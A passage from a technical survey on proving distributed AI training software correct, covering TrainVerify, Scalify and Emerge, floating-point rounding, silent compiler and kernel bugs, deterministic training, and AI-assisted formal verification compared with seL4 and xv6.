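TrainVerify can't shrink the arrays arbitrarily. A dimension that a matrix product sums over must keep at least two entries, or there would be no addition left to check. If an operation rearranges $N$ entries into $P$ rows of $Q$, the reduced sizes must still satisfy $P\cdot Q=N$. Each piece must also shrink along with the array it came from. TrainVerify looks for the smallest sizes that satisfy these constraints. These sizes depend on how many parts the plan creates, not on the original size of the arrays. Apart from some variation in the time spent searching for small sizes, verification took the same time whether a layer was 1,024 or 16,384 numbers wide.

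This theorem was wrong as first stated in Lu and colleagues' June 2025 preprint. It required the two versions of the computation to agree at only one output position, but "copy entry $i$" and "copy entry 0" agree at position 0 and, for most inputs, nowhere else. The statement published in October requires agreement at every position whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, which rules out this example.

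A smaller gap remains when the formula reads several values and their order doesn't matter. Consider

$$f(x)[i]=x[2i]+x[2i+1],\qquad g(x)[i]=x[3i]+x[i+1].$$

At position 0 both give $x[0]+x[1]$, and at position 1 both give $x[2]+x[3]$. At position 2, the first gives $x[4]+x[5]$ and the second gives $x[6]+x[3]$. Both functions meet the published definitions, so the theorem needs another condition to exclude them. A real execution plan is very unlikely to read its data in this pattern, so the gap probably has no practical effect. But the solver checks only the small arrays, and extending the result to large ones relies on a proof on paper, which can have gaps like this one.

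Some operations don't fit the theorem. The embedding layer at the start of a language model looks up each token's list of numbers in a table, so the row it reads depends on the data. Mixture-of-experts models have the same difficulty when they choose which few of their many sub-networks, or experts, will process each token. For the embedding layer, Lu and colleagues give the tokens fixed, distinct row numbers but keep the table's contents as unknowns. For the choice of experts, they check the inputs with a special rule and don't reduce the number of experts.

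### Results on large models

Lu and colleagues ran TrainVerify on plans for two families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Hours to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 16B | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 236B | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 2,048 | 9.0 |

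The proofs ran on one server with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. In the June preprint, which used a different server and an earlier version of the method, they took 47 hours for Llama 3 405B and 31 hours for DeepSeek-V3 671B. The plan for the largest DeepSeek model only approximates the one DeepSeek used, because nnScaler could not combine the forms of parallelism in the same way.

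To test whether TrainVerify catches real mistakes, the team recreated 14 bugs from the three frameworks in nnScaler or in its plans, using Llama 3 8B split across eight GPUs. TrainVerify rejected all 14 plans, each within a minute. It caught four bugs before it reached the algebra, two because an operation had no valid source for its data and two because arrays had the wrong shape. The other ten had consistent shapes and a valid order, and TrainVerify found them only when it compared the expressions. This is good evidence that TrainVerify catches the kinds of bug the team chose, though the team knew each bug in advance.

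More convincingly, TrainVerify found three classes of faulty plan in nnScaler that the team had not planted, and nnScaler's developers confirmed them. One class gave wrong results. Many language models get each token's position from a precomputed table, and these plans divided a text into parts without dividing the table, so every part began again at the first position. In the second class, several operations had the same output array, and in the third, the backward pass used an array that nothing had produced. Neither of these two classes caused harm in the cases the team saw, but both could after a later change to the framework.

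TrainVerify does not cover errors in how a program manages its memory. For example, mixed-precision training keeps a low-precision and a high-precision copy of the parameters, and a program might update only the low-precision one.

### Rewriting both graphs until they meet

Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present Scalify in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*. Scalify proves two graphs equal by applying rules that replace one expression with an equal one, instead of using an SMT solver. It puts both graphs into an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It starts from the relations between the inputs and applies its rules step by step. If the graphs' final outputs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

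Two rules are enough for the product of (1, 2) and (3, 4). Under the first rule, each GPU has a partial result if the program cuts the row and the column along the dimension that the product sums over. Under the second rule, an all-reduce turns partial results into the whole result. Without the all-reduce, the next operation receives a partial result where it needs a whole one, and no rule applies. Scalify then reports that operation and its line in the source code, but the developer still has to work out that the fault is a missing all-reduce a little earlier.

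Rearranged arrays are harder to check, because two sequences of operations can produce the same shape with the numbers in different places. In one bug from Amazon's software, a program treated an array as a list of texts when its numbers were ordered by position within the texts, so the contents were scrambled even though the shape was right. Scalify labels each dimension with a symbol, follows the symbols through both sequences, works out which rearrangement would make them match, and checks whether the program performs it.

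Scalify verified Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. TrainVerify took eight hours for a model of the same size, but the times are not directly comparable. Zulkifli and colleagues tested Scalify only on inference graphs, which describe how a finished model produces its output and contain no backward pass or optimizer. These graphs covered 32 processor cores on Amazon's Trainium chips, while TrainVerify's plan covered 8,192 GPUs. Scalify also does not yet support pipeline parallelism.

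Scalify's speed comes partly from its method. TrainVerify writes out expressions for individual entries on every device, while Scalify records one relation for a whole divided array. Scalify also reuses its work when a model repeats the same layer, and its running time did not grow with the number of cores. Zulkifli and colleagues say that it handles only inference because of their software tools, and that the techniques apply equally to training. That seems plausible, but a backward pass would make the graphs larger and probably require more rules, so how long it would take to verify training is still unknown.

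Scalify caught 17 of 19 known bugs, eight of which were missing or unnecessary all-reduces. The two it missed arose outside the graphs. It also found five new bugs in Amazon's software. In one, the program used inconsistent precision when calculating token positions. TrainVerify could not have found this bug, because it represents every value as an exact real number.

When Scalify verifies two graphs, they are equivalent, provided that its 25 hand-written general rules are correct. It can also fail to verify equivalent graphs because it lacks the rule needed to connect them. Zulkifli and colleagues go too far when they write that poor performance from a verified model can't be due to a software bug. Their own list of limitations includes timing errors that don't appear in the graph, and the code that runs each operation on the chip can also be wrong.

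### Comparing two implementations of one model

Developers also write the same model more than once. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains standard versions of many language models, while vLLM contains versions designed to run quickly. In *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026) ask whether two such versions compute the same function.

Rules written for splitting a model are little help here, because the two programs may use different operations throughout. For one layer of GPT-2, the Transformers library calls `addmm` and vLLM calls `linear`. One library's weight matrix is also the transpose of the other's. Writing a rule for every such difference would take a huge amount of work.

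Zhan and colleagues' system, Emerge, finds the rules itself. It runs both programs on the same inputs and looks for arrays whose values nearly match. From each match it guesses a general rule, such as

$$\mathrm{linear}(a,\,c^{\top},\,b)=\mathrm{addmm}(b,\,a,\,c),$$

where $\top$ exchanges rows and columns. Emerge then tries to confirm the guess. If the operations are simple enough, it uses Z3 to prove the rule. Otherwise it tests the rule on random inputs. Once it accepts a rule, it can use it again in later layers.

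Emerge established equivalence for five pairs of correct implementations, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. It used 86 rules, counting a rule again for each model that needed it, and proved 64 of them but only tested the other 22. The tested rules include those for attention, which vLLM computes in one large operation whose internal steps the graph does not show. Every layer of these models contains attention, so the conclusion that two whole models are equivalent depends on testing as well as proof. Zhan and colleagues saw no case where a tested rule led to a wrong conclusion, but they acknowledge that it could happen.

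Emerge caught 10 of 13 known bugs. Two of the three it missed were in parts of the program that the chosen inputs never reached, such as special handling for very long texts. Ordinary tests have the same weakness. Emerge also uncovered eight new problems, which developers confirmed. vLLM's version of Qwen1, a model from Alibaba, lacked an adjustment for long texts. Like Scalify, Emerge covers only inference.

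### What the equivalence proof takes on trust

TrainVerify takes the unsplit model as its specification, so it can miss errors in that model. Emerge found one such error in the Transformers library, which ignored GPT-2's setting for scaling attention weights when it used a faster method of computing attention. With the setting changed, an execution plan built from that code could pass verification and still train the wrong model. Comparing two independently written versions of the model can reveal such a mistake.

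Lu and colleagues also rely on nnScaler to produce both graphs they compare. If nnScaler drops an operation when it first reads the model code, the operation will be missing from both graphs, and they will match.

nnScaler also turns the verified plan into the program that actually runs, and TrainVerify does not check this step. The plan and the program can differ. When TrainVerify found backward-pass arrays that nothing had produced, the generated program was nevertheless correct, because PyTorch adds up gradients in its own way. There the plan was wrong and the program right. The opposite could also happen, and the proof would not reveal it. For the overall size of the gradient, the real code lies outside nnScaler's graph, so the team wrote an equivalent calculation and inserted it. A bug in the original calculation would escape unless they had copied it. TrainVerify also reduces the optimizer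 to a simple local update.

The lineage needs checking too. A wrong entry in the middle of the model should do no harm, because the entry has to be proved for the stage that produces the array, and that proof would fail. But the lineage of the inputs is not proved. TrainVerify assumes that the replicas' shares of the batch fit together into the whole batch. If a faulty data loader gives two replicas the same texts, the assumption is false and the theorem does not apply. The lineage of the final outputs defines what counts as the same result, so an auditor should read it as part of the theorem.

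Someone also has to write a symbolic version of each operation by hand. Lu and colleagues wrote 40 in 32 hours, in about 500 lines of code, which is modest for such a system. But a new model may use new operations, and each needs a correct definition and correct constraints on shrinking. If a definition is wrong in both graphs, the errors may cancel and the proof may still succeed.

Engineers sometimes change the calculation on purpose to save communication. In a large mixture-of-experts model, for instance, they may let each token use only experts on a few machines. TrainVerify would reject such a plan because it isn't equivalent to the original model. A user can tell TrainVerify to ignore the restriction and analyse a version of the plan that lets tokens use every expert. TrainVerify can then verify the rest of the plan, but the theorem applies to a slightly different computation from the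 one the machines perform. The people who approve the run have to judge separately whether the restriction is acceptable.

A data-flow graph does not include exact timing, so the proof also does not cover bugs that depend on which machine acts first. *Directed Neuro-Symbolic Stochastic Execution for Verification of Distributed Parallel AI Programs* (2026) gives the example of a training loop in which each worker adds one to a shared counter when its loss is low enough. If two workers read 5 from the counter at the same moment, both may write 6, leaving the counter at 6 instead of 7. The coordinator may then never detect that training should stop. Ordinary testing rarely finds this bug because it occurs only when the two workers access the counter within a few instructions of each other.

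The theorem also holds only in exact arithmetic and for one particular plan. If a machine fails and the run continues with the work divided differently, the new plan needs its own proof.

### Frameworks without a graph to verify

TrainVerify can't be applied directly to Megatron-LM, one of the frameworks whose bugs motivated it. Megatron-LM's developers write the splitting and communication into the program by hand, so there is no separate plan with lineage to compare. Lu and colleagues suggest recording a graph while such a program runs and adding the lineage through annotations. This should be feasible, since *TTrace* (2025) already uses short user-written annotations to match pieces of arrays with the whole arrays when it compares the numbers from a split run with those from a reference run. But someone would have to write the annotations, and the proof would assume they are correct.

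Newer frameworks still rely on numerical comparison. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a system for Huawei's Ascend processors, runs a training step in both a validation mode and the normal mode and checks that the gradients agree. The paper states that this is not a complete proof of equivalence. *ForgeTrain* (2026), a training framework written by AI agents, at first requires results that match a reference bit for bit. Later it lets the agents reorder additions and combine operations to speed up training. Because this changes the rounding, *ForgeTrain* then accepts a new version if its loss stays within the normal variation between runs and it performs equally well on later tests.

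## Rounding, compilers and kernels below the verified plan

A plan that TrainVerify has proved correct can still run incorrectly, because GPUs round numbers and because the compiler and kernels that turn the plan into GPU instructions have not been proved correct.

A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Around 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so the machine rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. As a result,

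$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0,\qquad (100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1.$$

TrainVerify treats these two expressions as equal because they are equal over the real numbers. On a computer, rounding can make their results differ, and such differences can invalidate a guarantee proved over the reals. George and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jia and Rinard, who used numerical error to refute claims that certain neural networks were robust to small changes in their input.

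### How the order of addition changes

Suppose a layer has to add the numbers 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, whose true sum is 2. Write $A$ for 100,000,000.

| Who adds what | Calculation | Result in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, from left to right | $((A+1)-A)+1$ | 1 |
| Two GPUs, each with one half of the list | $(A+1)+(-A+1)$ | 0 |
| Two GPUs, each with every second number | $(A-A)+(1+1)$ | 2 |

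All three ways of splitting the sum are valid, and a proof in exact arithmetic holds for each of them. Numbers in a real network rarely cancel this badly, so the results usually differ only in their last digits. But every matrix product consists of such sums, and the differences carry over into later layers.

The order of additions depends on the kernel and the batch size as well as the number of machines. Two kernels for the same matrix product may split a long sum into blocks of different sizes and add up each block before combining the results. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an investigation by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab into why a language model can answer the same prompt differently even with random sampling turned off. The main cause was that the kernels arranged their additions differently for different batch sizes. A user's answer could therefore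 depend on how many other requests the server was processing.

### Why error bounds don't separate noise from bugs

Each floating-point addition returns the true sum multiplied by $1+\delta$, where $|\delta|$ is at most $u$, the largest relative error of one rounding. When a program adds $n$ numbers, each number passes through at most $n-1$ additions. This leads to the standard bound on the difference between the computed sum $\hat s$ and the true sum $s$:

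$$|\hat s-s|\;\le\;(n-1)\,u\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|.$$

The bound holds for every order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, $u=2^{-24}$, or about 0.00000006. For the three numbers 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, the bound is about 24. The true sum is 1 and the actual error was at most 1, so the bound is correct but barely constrains the answer.

Training mostly uses shorter number formats. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has $u=2^{-8}$, so a single rounding can change a value by 0.4%, compared with 6% in a common 8-bit format. If a kernel added 4,096 numbers entirely in BF16, the error bound would be 16 times the sum of their absolute values, which allows practically any answer. Kernels reduce this error by adding in a longer format, but they usually store the result in 16 bits, and the next layer starts from that rounded result.

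The looseness then grows with depth. Suppose every layer adds a relative error of up to $\varepsilon$ and magnifies the error it receives by up to a factor $C$. After $L$ layers the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1+C+C^2+\dots+C^{L-1}).$$

With 128 layers and $C=1$, this is $128\,\varepsilon$. With $C=1.1$, it is about two million $\varepsilon$.

In a 128-layer model in BF16, *TTrace* found that correctly splitting the work changed intermediate results by about as much as a single rounding, while two real bugs changed them by roughly 100 times as much. A tolerance set at even the most favourable worst-case bound, $128\,\varepsilon$, would have let both bugs through. *TTrace* also proves that the *expected* error in the forward pass grows only in proportion to depth, but the proof assumes layers that hardly magnify small errors, which the paper justifies only for newly initialized transformers.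 Test tools therefore set their tolerances by measuring ordinary rounding differences.

People who test a whole training run usually compare losses, but rounding limits what they can learn from the comparison. In *AutoParallel*, Wang, Purandare and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta system that chooses how to split a model and builds its plans from rules that preserve the result apart from differences caused by the order of addition. To check the programs it produces, they trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for 1,000 steps on 32 GPUs, once with AutoParallel and once with an existing training system, using the same starting parameters and data. Over the last 100 steps, the losses differed by 0.80% on average. When they reran the existing system with a different layout of the same 32 GPUs, its loss differed from that of its first run by 0.82%.

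AutoParallel's deviation is no larger than an ordinary change of layout produces, which is good evidence against a serious bug. But a bug that shifts the loss by half a percent could go undetected in this kind of comparison. One Megatron-LM bug that *TTrace* describes took 4,000 steps to move the loss by 3%, four times as long as the AutoParallel test.

### Silent errors in compilers

A tensor compiler turns a data-flow graph into code for a particular chip. To make the code fast, it merges operations, reorders memory and replaces complicated operations with simpler ones. Any of these changes can alter the result without causing a crash.

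PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, also has to extract the graph from an ordinary Python program. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, studied cases where it silently produces wrong results. They collected 2,542 closed reports that mentioned the compiler, covering the two years up to April 2025. Removing feature requests, crashes, duplicates, unconfirmed reports and bugs with no established cause left 116.

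| Where the error arose | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting an array in place | 25 | The compiler loses track of two names for the same memory |
| Generating low-level code | 23 | The code uses a less accurate formula for a special function |
| Replacing an operation with simpler ones | 21 | A negative setting puts a dimension in the wrong position |
| Reading the Python program | 18 | The compiler adds where the program had redefined addition as multiplication |
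| Memory layout | 14 | The code reads the wrong entries of an array stored in an unusual order |
| Reusing an old graph | 5 | The compiler misses a change in the model's internal state |
| Other | 10 | A compiler option changes the rounding |

In an example of the reuse problem, a model looks up the next entry in the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it runs, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. A test that runs the compiled model only once would miss the error, because the first output is correct.

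The 116 bugs are only those that somebody noticed and developers fixed, so they don't show how often a compiled model is wrong. The problem is still serious. Of 296 PyTorch reports that developers marked as high priority in one year, 57 were about wrong results from the compiler, almost as many as were about compiler crashes. One such bug kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging during training.

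Li and colleagues also tried five fuzzers, programs that automatically generate many test cases, on the 77 bugs they could reproduce. Together the fuzzers caught 26. They caught none of the 15 that arose in reading the Python program or reusing a graph, partly because they mostly vary the numerical operations rather than the surrounding Python code. The team then had a language model rewrite existing tests to resemble past bugs. This exposed 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

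Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows how hard such a bug can be to find in production. The company's Claude models had next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips could convert some operations to 32 bits, which run faster on those chips. Different parts of the calculation could then give different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. The conversion turned out to be intended behaviour, controlled by an option that was on by default.

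In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which had been hiding a second problem. A fast, approximate operation for finding the most probable tokens could pick entirely the wrong ones, though this happened only with some model setups and some batch sizes. The error also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

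Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. The company's evaluations had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Two unrelated faults in the same weeks made the problem harder to diagnose. The engineers switched to the exact operation and moved some calculations to 32 bits, which made the system slightly slower. The bug occurred while Claude was answering users, but training code passes through the same kinds of compiler, and occasional errors of this sort could go unnoticed in a training run.

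### Proving that kernels have no races

Kernels are much smaller than compilers, and researchers have made rapid progress in verifying them. They try to prove three main properties. A memory-safe kernel never reads or writes outside the memory it is allowed to use. A race-free kernel never lets two operations access the same memory in an undetermined order when at least one of them writes. A kernel is equivalent to a simpler reference program if both compute the same function.

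Races are common because a fast kernel does several things at once. One group of threads starts copying the next block of data into on-chip memory while another group multiplies the current block. Special hardware does the copying and multiplying in the background, so the threads have to wait at barriers until it finishes. If the programmer forgets a wait, the kernel may still work on nearly every run.

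*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) reports such a mistake in FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels. One kernel could reuse a piece of memory before other threads had finished reading it, yet the kernel passed all 1,534 of its tests. When the team inserted an artificial delay before the last read, 637 of those tests gave wrong results. After they added one more barrier, all 1,534 passed despite the delay.

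SentryWard, the team's verifier, covers every possible timing without trying them one by one:

1. It fixes the array sizes and unrolls the loops, so that each thread has a finite list of instructions.
2. It simulates the kernel once and records which events open each barrier. It then checks that the same events open the same barrier in every other possible run.
3. From this it builds a graph of which operations must come before which. If two operations conflict and the graph doesn't order them, the kernel has a race.
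4. If there are no races, the output depends only on the input. SentryWard works out the formula for each output and compares it with a reference written in PyTorch.

The second step is hard because some NVIDIA barriers count the bytes that have yet to arrive. Suppose a thread announces one copy and then another. If the first copy finishes before the second announcement, the count reaches zero and the barrier opens early, so the next threads read a block that hasn't arrived yet. SentryWard searches for any partial set of events that could bring the count to zero too soon.

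Wu and colleagues applied SentryWard to 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers. It verified 105, typically in about 15 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors. Another 17 were beyond its scope because their control flow wasn't fixed in advance. Two differed from their references on some permitted inputs, and one reached the limits set for the analysis. Developers have since fixed problems in several widely used libraries. For FlashAttention, a popular attention library, SentryWard verified only 2 of 21 configurations and flagged 16.

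A flagged kernel can still give correct answers. One kernel in NVIDIA's CUTLASS library lacked a necessary wait, but a recent version of NVIDIA's compiler inserted it. The proof for a verified kernel holds only for one set of array sizes and for exact real numbers. It also assumes that every thread sees a write as soon as it happens, which real GPUs don't guarantee.

### Memory safety, equivalence and rounding

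AI systems now write many kernels, so several groups also use AI to write the proofs. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system in which a language model annotates a kernel with the conditions it needs and the facts that should hold at each point. A conventional verifier then checks the annotations. To make sure the language model hasn't changed the kernel itself, the system strips the annotations and compares the result with the original, byte for byte.

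KernelArmor checked 740 programs containing 1,370 kernels. It proved memory safety and freedom from races for 84 programs, reported potential bugs in 582 and reached no conclusion on 74. More than half of the reported bugs were integer overflows, but many of these occur only with unusually large inputs. In one kernel, multiplying item number 65,536 in a batch by 32,768 channels gives 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer. Most of the 740 programs were AI-written solutions to benchmark problems. In a separate set of 28 carefully optimized programs, KernelArmor verified 25.

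When an AI agent received the verifier's feedback while writing, all 77 attempts at optimizing a kernel produced a final version that passed, compared with 12 of 77 without the feedback. The kernels written with feedback kept, on average, 99% of the speed that agents reached without verification. Proving simple safety properties therefore need not make kernels slower.

KernelArmor doesn't check that a kernel computes the right function, and it assumes that NVIDIA's library routines are correct. Each proof also depends on conditions that the language model wrote. An auditor should read these conditions, because the proof doesn't cover any input they exclude, even if the training program uses it.

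Equivalence is harder to establish. *ProofWright* (2025), an earlier system, established memory safety and freedom from races for 74% of a set of AI-written kernels for single operations, but it established equivalence only for some kernels that process each array entry separately. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) introduced Volta, which compares the compiled code of more complex kernels, including matrix products. *LARK* (2026) uses Lean to verify AI-written kernels, but its theorem does not cover rounding, overflow or the order of addition. SentryWard's equivalence proofs also leave out rounding. For a sum, SentryWard checks that the kernel includes every term exactly once, in any order.

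So most of these proofs stop at the same place as TrainVerify's. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) is an exception, combining safety proofs with Lean proofs that two programs agree in 32-bit arithmetic. For shorter formats, *FloatLib* (2026) provides software arithmetic and proves in Lean that this arithmetic follows its specification. The library can also use the processor's built-in arithmetic, but the proof doesn't cover that option.

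Verification of whole tensor compilers is less advanced. Koonce's Lean project relies on the compiler IREE, which the accompanying book, *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, treats as impossible to prove correct. The project instead requires three independent checks to agree on the gradient: numerical differentiation, a parallel version in JAX, and a comparison of results from different processors and software.

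Another solution is to verify the compiler's output each time. SentryWard does this for single kernels. It reads PTX, the low-level code that compilers generate for NVIDIA's GPUs, so a mistake by an earlier compiler would show up in the proof. NVIDIA's software still has to translate PTX into machine instructions, as the missing wait in CUTLASS illustrates, and even if every kernel is correct, the compiler may have connected them incorrectly.

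### Getting the same bits every time

If a program always adds in the same order, its rounding errors are the same on every run. A run is deterministic if repeating it gives exactly the same bits. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry because it lets engineers repeat a run to diagnose a problem or measure the effect of a change.

The backward pass of attention is a particular obstacle. Hundreds of processors within a GPU work on different parts of it, and several may contribute to the same gradient. It is fastest for each to add its contribution as soon as it is ready, but the order of addition then varies with slight differences in timing. A deterministic kernel fixes the order, so some processors have to wait. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that this makes the backward pass 24% slower in FlashAttention-3 and 19% slower in FlashAttention-4.

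Better designs have reduced the slowdown from determinism. *DASH* schedules the work so that processors wait less, which makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* instead uses a form of addition whose result doesn't depend on the order, so no processor has to wait. With it, a full training step of a billion-parameter model took within 0.5% of the time it took with nondeterministic kernels. Three separate runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical parameters. These results suggest that the attention kernel need no longer be a reason to give up determinism, although frontier runs are vastly larger.

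Determinism slows a model more when it generates text, because the batch size keeps changing. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that keep the same order of operations for every batch size and got identical outputs in 1,000 repetitions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that this initially reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the overhead to about 34%.

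This also matters when training with reinforcement learning, where one program generates text with the current model and another calculates how to update the model from that text. The two programs often use different kernels and different numbers of GPUs, so they assign different probabilities to the same tokens. The update may then use probabilities that differ from those used to generate the text. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that produce bit-for-bit identical results in both programs, even if the programs divide the model among different numbers of GPUs.

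A setting labelled "deterministic" doesn't guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (2026) tested such settings in SGLang and a similar program, vLLM, by comparing the raw scores a model gives every possible next token. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. The fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between processing a text all at once and generating it token by token. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches. Vosti's own kernels, which come with proofs, matched every time on both models.

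A deterministic program repeats its results, but those results can still be wrong. Computing $(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000$ in 32-bit floating point returns 0 every time, although the exact answer is 1. If two runs of a deterministic program with the same code, data and layout differ by even one bit, something other than rounding has gone wrong, so engineers can replay a step to look for a faulty machine.

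## What a proof costs and how to judge one

All existing proofs for training software depend on code that nobody has proved correct, such as compilers, matrix libraries and GPU drivers. In principle people could verify that code too, but for decades it would have cost far too much.

The usual benchmark for how much work a proof takes is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls other programs' access to memory and the processor). In 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the assembly and the code that starts the machine. It took 200,000 lines, written by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including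 the design, the kernel and new tools, and about 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself.

Counting only those 12 person-years, each person verified about 625 lines a year. A training stack, from the framework down to the drivers, has millions of lines. At seL4's rate, each million lines would take 1,600 person-years to verify, and developers would have rewritten much of the code long before the proof was finished.

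Where people did produce a proof, it seems to have worked. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave like their source code. The seL4 project's page on its own proofs quotes researchers who tested C compilers on randomly generated programs. After about six CPU-years, they had found no case where the CompCert version then under development silently produced a wrong program. It was the only compiler they tested for which this was true.

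### Proofs written by AI

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes engineers' sudden interest in formal verification to AI coding. Engineers had long thought verification was useful in a few niches at best. AI agents write programs that people don't fully understand, which creates a need for proofs, but they also make proofs faster to produce.

The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. As Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, explains, the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. They therefore already had fuzz tests, small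 programs that feed the library the strings of bytes that a fuzzer generates. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a theorem:

$$\text{for every input } s \text{ smaller than 64 MB, the program run on } s \text{ exits normally.}$$

"Exits normally" excludes crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their own code). A fuzzer could never try every input, since there are about $10^{48}$ possible inputs of 20 bytes.

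Claude proved no-crash theorems for 239 test programs in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The theorems are about a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, checked the proofs. They total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

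Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler or rewrite the library in a special language. But a proof about a RISC-V program doesn't cover the x86 version of the same library, which most servers run. That gap may close soon. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

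While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and prepared fixes for them. Some proofs covered more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. To check that description, the team ran 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

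The method has known limits in handling threads, libraries loaded at runtime, and hardware faults, and a large training run involves all three. The no-crash theorem is also a weak guarantee for training code, since a missing all-reduce doesn't cause a crash.

The small teaching operating system xv6 is a better comparison with seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe verifying xv6 with Claude Code agents. The agents wrote most of the proofs, while the researchers designed the overall approach and many of the specifications. Their prompts totaled about three times the length of the paper.

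| | seL4 | xv6 | OSS-Fuzz libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 239 test programs |
| What the theorem guarantees | The code does what a full specification requires | The kernel stays in a valid state, and certain commands print only permitted output | The program exits normally |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million | 180 million |
| Time | About 25 person-years | 102 days | A few weeks |

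The times measure different things, and the theorems differ in strength. For example, a version of xv6 that never printed anything would satisfy its theorem. Even so, the work has shrunk from decades of expert labour to a few months. The xv6 proof also covers details that the 2009 proof left out, including the boot code and the assembly, and it revealed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs.

### What this means for training software

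None of these proofs covers a distributed training run. Systems such as KernelArmor and LARK have produced AI-written proofs for GPU code, but only one kernel at a time. Proofs for a framework or a communication library would require reasoning about many processors and machines acting at once.

The xv6 proof shows that concurrent code can be verified on a small scale, since it covers eight processor cores sharing memory. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich found their agents poor at reasoning about concurrency. People had to work out which part of the program controlled which data at each moment before the agents could do the proofs. The researchers also started from an official formal description of RISC-V processors. Anyone verifying a training run would need equally precise descriptions of the GPUs and the network.

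Frequent code changes would have ruined a proof like seL4's but are now less of a problem. Any edit to xv6 can change instructions and addresses throughout the compiled kernel and break proofs everywhere. Each time proofs broke, an agent repaired them within several hours.

### Reading the theorem

Nobody can read 180 million lines of proof, but the proof assistant checks every step, so an auditor's time is better used examining the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to do this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to judging claims that Lean has checked a proof.

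His starting point is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as

$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n\quad\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c \text{ and all } n\geq 3.$$

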